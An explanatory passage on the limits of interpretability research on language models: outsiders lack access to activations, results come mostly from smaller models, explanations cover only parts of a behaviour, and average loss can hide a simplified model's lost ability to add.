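Anyone can read a rule that a model states, but probes and interventions require access to the model's activations, which outsiders have only when the weights are public. The detailed results above mostly come from models with 35 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading systems. Cammarata reports that he could understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. But testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the companies knows whether these techniques work on models whose designs are secret.

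Most explanations also cover only part of a behaviour. The 43 heads that affect the count of black dots might not be the ones that affect the count of legs, and a rule for two-digit addition explains little about how a model solves word problems. Researchers tend to choose simple tasks with a single correct answer, because they can easily make pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. Such pairs are much harder to make for an unfamiliar game or an open problem in mathematics, where the model may take thousands of steps.

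A simplified model could predict ordinary text almost as well as the original and still have lost much of its ability to add. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the selected parts of one model, its loss rose by just 2.9%. But loss is an average over all kinds of text. If arithmetic made up 1% of the tokens, with the same loss as the rest, doubling the loss on arithmetic would raise the average by only 1%.
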